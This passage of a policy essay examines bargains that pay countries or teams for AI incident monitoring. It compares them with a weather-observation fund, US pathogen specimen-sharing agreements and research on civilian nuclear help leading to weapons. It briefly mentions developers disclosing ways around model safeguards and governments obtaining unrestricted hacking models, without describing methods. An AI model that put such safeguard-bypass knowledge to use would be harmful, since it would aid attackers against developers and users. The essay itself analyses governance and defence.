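### Free-riding among funders and developers

Paying contributors moves part of the free-rider problem to the funders. By April 2026 SOFF had pledges of $152.5 million, 60% of it from Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Ireland. Ireland had pledged more than the United States. Germany, Britain and China supplied technical advisers but were not funders, although better weather observations help their forecasters too. In February 2025 the fund postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia because it was short of money. It approved them a year later, but needs another $150 million by 2027.

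AI developers would face the same temptation. Suppose the Kenyan team's reports are worth $40,000 a year to each of five developers. Together they gain $200,000 from a team that costs $150,000, but none of them would pay for it alone. If one developer had most of the Kenyan market and gained $160,000, it would pay the full $150,000 itself, and its competitors would benefit for free.

Developers can also free-ride on each other's disclosures. When one company reveals a new way around its safeguards, it alone faces the legal and commercial consequences, while its rivals can quietly check their own models for the same weakness. This gives each company a reason to wait for another to go first. Legal protection for sharing would reduce those consequences, but as the cyber programme shows, that may not be enough to make companies share.

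Agreement is easier among the few frontier developers than it would be among 190 governments. Each developer could promise to pay into a monitoring fund only if the others did, so nobody would have to go first. But one refusal could then stop the fund, and the nearly empty Cali Fund is a reason not to rely on voluntary payments.

A compulsory levy would be more dependable. A government or bloc with a large market could require every developer that sells there to pay a small share of its revenue into the fund, using market access as the ozone treaty used access to trade. At 0.01%, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $2 million a year, enough for 13 teams like the one in Kenya. The levy would raise little from a developer that gives away an open-weight model, even though local reports matter most for such models. The government could collect some of the shortfall from cloud companies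 that charge customers to run these models.

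## One shared system or rival deals

A government that pays for AI monitoring may want to keep the results to itself. If the United States funded the fraud desk in Nairobi and China funded one in Dar es Salaam, the two deals would produce more evidence, but each government might see only half of what the desks found about the same scam.

### What "safer" would mean

The number of signed agreements is a poor measure of safety, because a country can sign and then send nothing. A bargain over AI monitoring makes the world safer to the extent that:

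- somebody observes uses of AI that nobody observed before, such as open-weight models in rural hospitals;
- warnings reach people who can act on them sooner;
- analysts can compare records from different places;
- someone repairs the fault or protects the people at risk; and
- the benefits do not spread dangerous capabilities.

The deal has to be compared with what would have happened without it. If Kenya's fraud desk would have reported the Swahili phone script anyway, paying for the report only adds cost.

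Comparable records are an easily overlooked benefit of a shared system. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* counts over 7,900 AI incidents documented in 2024, using data from the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 that year. The monitor gathers news stories automatically, while volunteers and editors compile the database. A country that switched from the database to the monitor could appear to have a thirtyfold rise in harm.

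The harm from spreading a dangerous capability can outweigh everything else on the list. If a hacking tool reached a criminal group, for example, a thousand extra reports of bad medical advice would not make up for it.

### When separate systems do harm

Fragmentation means that evidence from one arrangement does not reach the people who need it in another, or reaches them in a form they cannot use. Several arrangements can coexist without fragmentation. Kenya might monitor AI through its central bank and Uganda through a university, and each might find failures that the other's method would miss.

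*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who argues more broadly for variety because several international bodies covering the same ground can experiment and learn from one another. Chesterman finds this optimistic because countries have little willingness to coordinate on AI.

We can estimate the damage using the earlier telemetry example, in which twelve countries each supply 50,000 sessions and one session in every 200,000 contains a dangerous mistake. The estimate compares pooling all the sessions with splitting the countries into two blocs of six, assuming that monitors recognise every mistake.

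| | One shared pool | Each of two separate blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 95% | 78% |
| Chance of at least two failures | 80% | 44% |

The chance that somebody finds a failure is still 95% after the split, since the twelve countries search the same sessions. But each bloc is now less likely to find one itself, and much less likely to find the second case that would rule out a fluke. If the blocs told each other about every case, their chances would return to 95% and 80%, even with separate funders, staff and rules. Sharing findings is therefore more important than having a single institution.

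### The American health agreements

The closest current test of rival deals is in health. In September 2025, after dismantling its main foreign aid agency, the United States announced an "America First Global Health Strategy", which offers countries money for HIV, malaria and other programmes through separate agreements, each with conditions. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* counts 36 countries that had signed by 19 November 2026. The 35 agreements whose values are public are worth at least $26.7 billion in total. The recipients will pay roughly 40% of that, and the United States will pay the other $16 billion or so.

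Some countries also signed a "specimen sharing agreement", which commits them to send the United States samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists eleven, all with African countries. The State Department has published nine. It has reported the other two, with Uganda and Ethiopia, to Congress but has not disclosed the texts. This probably explains why the Associated Press counted "at least nine" in October (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*).

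*US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens*, in Health Policy Watch, gave the first account of the American template. It reported that countries would have to share within five days of detecting a pathogen, and that this duty would last 25 years. Bass later published the full template in *First look*. The template confirms the 25 years, but the five days start when the United States makes a request. The US government may then pass the material to as many as ten American organisations.

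In return, a country can ask for any medical product developed "primarily" from its samples. The United States would rank that request immediately after its own needs and try to supply the product at or below the price it pays. Bass points out that the pricing term is weak protection because American prices are high. The HIV prevention drug lenacapavir costs $28,000 per person per year in the United States and $55 in low-income countries.

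Despite the 25-year term, either side could leave with a year's notice once the aid agreement had ended. But a country that left could not get its samples back or stop the United States from using them.

### What the signatories changed

Countries did not simply accept the template. The table compares it with six of the signed agreements.

| Agreement | Time to start sharing after a request | Term | Must the US give notice when it passes samples on? | Limit on American recipients |
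|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 5 days | 25 years | No | 10 |
| Lesotho | 5 days | 5 years | No | 10 |
| Nigeria | 5 days | 5 years, renewable | Yes | None |
| Mozambique | 8 working days, with national approval | 5 years | Yes | None |
| Malawi | 7 days | 7 years | Yes | 10 |
| Cameroon | 5 days | 10 years, renewable | No | 10 |
| Eswatini | 7 days | 10 years | No | 10 |

Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* analysed seven agreements in July and credited Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique with the main improvements. Public Citizen is an American advocacy group that opposes the deals and has sued the State Department for the documents, so its account needs checking against the official texts.

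The U.S. Department of State's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) with Nigeria supports the group's claim. The United States promises Nigeria "priority access" to products, without the wording that puts other countries behind American demand. It must acknowledge Nigeria's contribution in publications, and it "intends" to share relevant findings. It will also help arrange donations of products, but it may pay for them with aid it has already promised Nigeria, so the donations could cost it nothing extra.

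Mozambique gained less, because the U.S. Department of State's text still places it behind American needs, although it can spend its aid money on the products. Mozambican authorities must also approve each transfer, but they may not refuse unreasonably. Public Citizen reports that Uganda was promised access "proportional to country needs", along with acknowledgement and notice. The group obtained that text independently, and no official version is public.

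Some of these changes have both benefits and drawbacks. Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique will learn who receives their samples, but the limit of ten recipients no longer applies, so more companies can get the samples.

Public Citizen's July count is also out of date. The U.S. Department of State's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2026) with Malawi contains both notice and acknowledgement, and keeps the limit. Lesotho secured a much shorter term, but its agreement with the department leaves the template's benefits unchanged, as does Eswatini's ten-year agreement.

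The group seems too hopeful in suggesting that African countries could put all their data in common databases instead of sending it directly to the United States. The texts allow a country to use a public database for sequences "if requested by the U.S. Government", which appears to leave the choice to Washington. The country would still have to send physical samples.

The most divisive clause is in Cameroon's deal. According to the U.S. Department of State's text, if both governments agree that a specimen is too small to share with the United States, Cameroon may not share it with any other country or outside body either. That would exclude even a WHO laboratory that could have worked with such a small sample. If Cameroon later obtains more material from the same case, it must send that material to the United States within 48 hours of its becoming available.

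### Which countries refused

At least three countries kept American health aid without signing a specimen agreement. Kenya was the first to sign a health deal, but Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya will share outbreak data only on request, and only if its regulators approve and the data relate to work the United States supports. Tanzania's health minister has also denied signing a specimen agreement. Zambia held out until October and then accepted a $3.6 billion package, of which its health minister expected $1.5 billion from the United States. He said the revised deal "has no reference to any specimen sharing conditions".

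Other countries may have lost aid by refusing. Zimbabwe rejected its deal in February 2026, partly because it would supply raw material for research with no assurance of receiving the products. In September the United States announced that it had ended all health aid to Zimbabwe. It also announced that it would phase out HIV funding for Namibia, which had reportedly rejected some of the clauses, but neither government publicly linked the phase-out to the rejection. ProPublica reports that Ghana also turned down the first offer it received.

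Courts can interrupt a deal too. Kenya's health agreement gives the United States access to health data for seven years, two years longer than the aid lasts. After a Kenyan senator sued, the High Court suspended the agreement, then in May let work proceed while it considers the case. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) argues that such agreements will last only if they fit local data law. That applies directly to AI logs, which can contain the same kind of private medical information.

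Uganda accepted a particularly broad version, which gives the United States real-time access to nine Ugandan health data systems, also for seven years. The State Department told ProPublica that it receives only aggregated data without personal details. Even if that is true, direct access lets a foreign government look at far more than it could by submitting queries and receiving only counts.

### Do these deals undercut the WHO talks?

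The argument against the deals is that they would let companies bypass any future WHO system. The Africa Group's federated model would require a company to accept benefit-sharing terms before it learned anything from a sequence, but a specimen agreement lets the US government give the same sequence to an American company that has made no such commitment. Public Citizen warns that companies could ask to be chosen as recipients to avoid those terms.

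Each signatory also accepts that taking part in a multilateral system "shall not prejudice its compliance" with the US agreement. Nigeria may therefore join a WHO system, but it can't cite that system's rules to refuse a US request. The South Centre, a think tank founded by developing countries, argues in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) that the deals would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic.

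The case for the deals is that they already exist. The six agreements in the table came into force in January and February 2026, with deadlines of about a week. Patnaik (2026) reports in *A Closer Look* that the WHO's negotiators were still holding informal consultations at the start of December. The template for the American aid agreements already calls for countries to notify the US government within a day of detecting an outbreak, a deadline still in dispute at the WHO. If a dangerous virus appeared in Malawi tomorrow, a legal duty to send it to one capable government would be better than no duty.

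But a duty to share doesn't guarantee that samples arrive, and the agreements don't require either side to publish how many have been shared. Coverage is also patchy. During this year's Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, told ProPublica that the United States needed data and samples from all nine neighbouring countries. Only two of the nine, Rwanda and Uganda, have specimen agreements, according to Public Citizen's list. The State Department replied that it had acted quickly and given over $270 million to the fight against Ebola.

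There is little evidence that the deals caused the deadlock at the WHO. Governments had postponed the annex months before the first deal. The deals have also not stopped African governments from asking for more, since Public Citizen cites reports that over 80% of the Africa Group's members endorse the federated model. The stronger criticism is that if the talks succeed, eleven countries will have promised the same material on two sets of terms.

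### Rival offers in AI

No government has yet offered AI in exchange for monitoring on this scale. The existing arrangements mostly promote sales, investment or political alignment.

| Arrangement | What participants get | What monitoring they owe in return |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, July 2025 | Help with AI in public services, and possible investment | A voluntary exchange of technical information on security |
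| Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, 2026 | Usage data and research credits | Nothing binding |
| American AI Exports Program, launched in October 2025 | Packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications | Nothing under the founding order |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 | Cooperation and help with AI skills | Nothing specified in the proposal |
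| United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created in August 2025 | Scientific assessments and a place in the discussion | Nothing |

The British memorandum comes closest to a monitoring bargain, because Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise that OpenAI wants. But the exchange is voluntary, and a country without such an institute could not offer the same. Anthropic's February 2026 memorandum with Rwanda is more typical of what a poorer country can expect. It covers AI in health and education, so it is closer to aid combined with market building.

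The American programme is openly competitive, and its stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. In a July 2025 order, President Trump asked companies to form groups to sell complete sets of AI technology abroad, with government help on financing and diplomacy. The order has no provision for buyers to report incidents, but a purchase could still help monitoring if the contract required the new data centre to keep comparable logs.

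China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, with particular attention to developing countries. China's action plan from the same month also favours sharing information about AI safety threats. Neither the proposal nor the plan requires countries to share anything in return for help. Because Chinese open-weight models run in many countries, a Chinese-led body could add useful evidence, but only if its findings reached institutes outside China.

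The United Nations has the widest membership but the least to trade. Its panel of 40 experts can summarise research but can't order a developer to hand over logs. The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Chesterman, who worked on an earlier UN report on AI, recalls that governments had "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious in 2024. He also notes that a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, so even an agreement among all governments would need those companies' cooperation.

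These arrangements compete for customers and influence more than for monitoring data. That could change if a superpower began to treat AI incident reports as it now treats pathogen samples. A country that depended on American cloud credits would then face a choice much like Zimbabwe's.

### When peaceful help leads to weapons

The benefit offered in a bargain can also reduce safety. The longest record comes from nuclear energy. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the treaty supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology.

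*Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examined whether this kind of help backfires. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and used statistical models to compare countries that received more and less help, allowing for other influences such as wealth and military disputes. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists.

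For example, Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

The risk rose sharply in relative terms, but from a very low level. Only about thirty countries have ever explored nuclear weapons, and ten have built them, while well over a hundred have received some civilian help. Suppose help triples a country's yearly chance of starting a programme, from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. After ten years, 97% of recipients would still not have started one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the other 3% would cause.

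In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is a closer parallel to a monitoring bargain because the agency also carries out inspections. They found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel.

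Critics reasonably reply that the causation may run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, and researchers can't observe its private intentions. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, blames "sensitive" help, such as technology for enriching uranium, rather than ordinary civilian cooperation.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argues that such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more painful, which offsets the technical advantage. Miller studied energy programmes rather than foreign help, so he doesn't directly refute Fuhrmann, but his explanation is encouraging for a bargain that combines benefits with close observation.

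### How far the comparison with AI holds

As with nuclear technology, the same AI skills can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Someone who learns to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack also learns something about planning one. Governments under military threat were the most likely to turn civilian nuclear help into weapons programmes, and they may also be the most eager to take part in such tests.

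AI can be misused sooner than nuclear technology, which makes it more dangerous in one respect. A bomb programme takes years and needs large facilities, so inspectors have time to find it, but a government that obtained an unrestricted hacking model could use it the same day. If the government had a copy of the model's parameters, the developer couldn't take them back.

In other respects, AI is easier to control than nuclear technology. A developer can watch how a customer uses a hosted model and switch it off, which Canada could not do with a reactor in India. Most of the benefits in a monitoring bargain, such as a Kenyan fraud investigator's salary, would also add very little danger.

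The disagreement between Fuhrmann and Kroenig therefore matters most for benefits in between, such as training in cyber evaluation. If Fuhrmann is right, even this training carries some risk and should go only to people who need it. Funders need only guard unrestricted models and the methods for building them, the AI equivalents of enrichment technology, if Kroenig is right. Cautious funders can act on Fuhrmann's view without hindering most local monitoring, which requires no knowledge of weapons or hacking.

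### The argument that bargains make the world safer

The argument in favour has four premises:

1. Important AI failures happen where developers and AI safety institutes can't see them.
2. Rewards bring in evidence that contributors would not otherwise supply.
3. That evidence reaches someone who can act on it.
4. The rewards cause less harm than the evidence prevents.

Failures most plausibly go unseen when hospitals and banks run open-weight models on their own servers. This is less plausible for hosted models, because the developer has the logs.

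The health deals only partly support the idea that rewards bring in evidence. The United States had about $16 billion to offer and obtained publicly confirmable specimen agreements from eleven countries. The other 25 signed aid agreements, and some openly declined to promise specimens. A reward also works poorly if it is too broad. Zambia could get money for HIV treatment without supplying any virus specimens, whereas the African countries that received the meningitis vaccine had to report the disease to get it.

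Even when evidence arrives, the party that bargained for it may not pass it on. None of the six specimen agreements requires the United States to warn a contributor's neighbours. An AI developer has a stronger reason to act, because repairing its hosted model protects its own customers everywhere, but it has less reason to tell a competitor that the same trick might work on the competitor's model.

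Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends almost entirely on which rewards the parties choose. It is easy to accept that they do when the rewards are salaries and language testing, but very hard when the rewards are unrestricted models.

### The argument that bargains divide it

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The parties with the most to offer are rivals.
2. They will demand evidence first, or for themselves alone.
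3. Contributors are too weak to refuse.
4. The resulting deals displace a shared system that would have worked better.

The United States and China are clearly rivals, and leading developers compete as well, but rivals don't always demand exclusivity. Cameroon's agreement is the only one of the six that forbids sharing with others, and only when a specimen is too small to divide. Kenya can send the same AI incident report to Anthropic, a Chinese laboratory and the OECD. Because scarcity could not justify sole possession, a funder that asked for it would be seeking secrecy or commercial advantage.

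Contributors have some bargaining power, though not much. Public Citizen's *“America First” Global Health Agreements* finds that every country whose specimen agreement is available shortened the 25-year term. Zambia removed the specimen clauses altogether, though Zimbabwe lost its aid. Bargaining as a bloc might have spared countries from finding out one at a time what the United States would accept.

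The claim about displacing a shared system is the least certain for AI, because no global AI monitoring system exists and a deal between Kenya and one developer would take nothing away from the network of AI safety institutes. The danger is that many countries, say twenty, could sign incompatible contracts. Each would then have staff, software and legal duties that fit one partner, and anyone who later tried to build a shared system would have to persuade them all to change.

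### Clauses that keep a deal open

The parties to an AI bargain can avoid much of this danger when they write the contract, most easily by requiring a common report format. A paid monitoring team should always record the date, the language, the type of harm and how sure it is that AI was involved. It should also record the model and version if it knows them, although the OECD's form leaves these optional. Two rival funders could then pay different teams and still compare their records.

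The contract should also state who may pass reports on. At a minimum, the contributor should remain free to send any report to anyone, subject to privacy law and to a short delay for details that would help an attacker. The developer should tell the contributor whenever it gives a report to someone else, as the United States must now do for Nigeria, Mozambique and Malawi. Anyone who receives the report should accept the same duties as the developer. The health agreements lack this last rule, so a company can get a sample from the US government without promising anything to the country that supplied it.

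Most-favoured terms would give every contributor the best conditions that any of them obtains. This reduces the advantage of pressuring weak countries one by one. But it can be expensive if it covers payments. Suppose a developer pays ten teams $150,000 a year each, and Tanzania asks for $180,000 because it has unusually useful hospital logs. Under a most-favoured clause, the developer would have to pay all ten teams the extra $30,000, or $300,000 a year in total, so it would probably refuse. The clause works better for rights, such as access to full test results, which cost little to extend to everyone. Contributors can only claim the best terms if they know what others received, so the contracts would have to be public. The State Department has kept many of its health agreements secret, and told ProPublica that it was protecting negotiations still under way.

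Contributors should not have to keep sharing after their benefits end. Under the agreements with Cameroon and Malawi, if either country leaves, the United States still owes benefits on samples it has already received. An AI contract could likewise require a developer to keep repairing faults and returning test results for as long as it uses a contributor's data.

Finally, the contract could let a shared system take precedence. The specimen agreements, by contrast, require a country to honour the American terms whatever else it joins. A monitoring contract between Kenya and a developer could provide that, if Kenya joins an international reporting system with at least equal protection, the team will send its reports there and the developer will keep paying the team's salaries.
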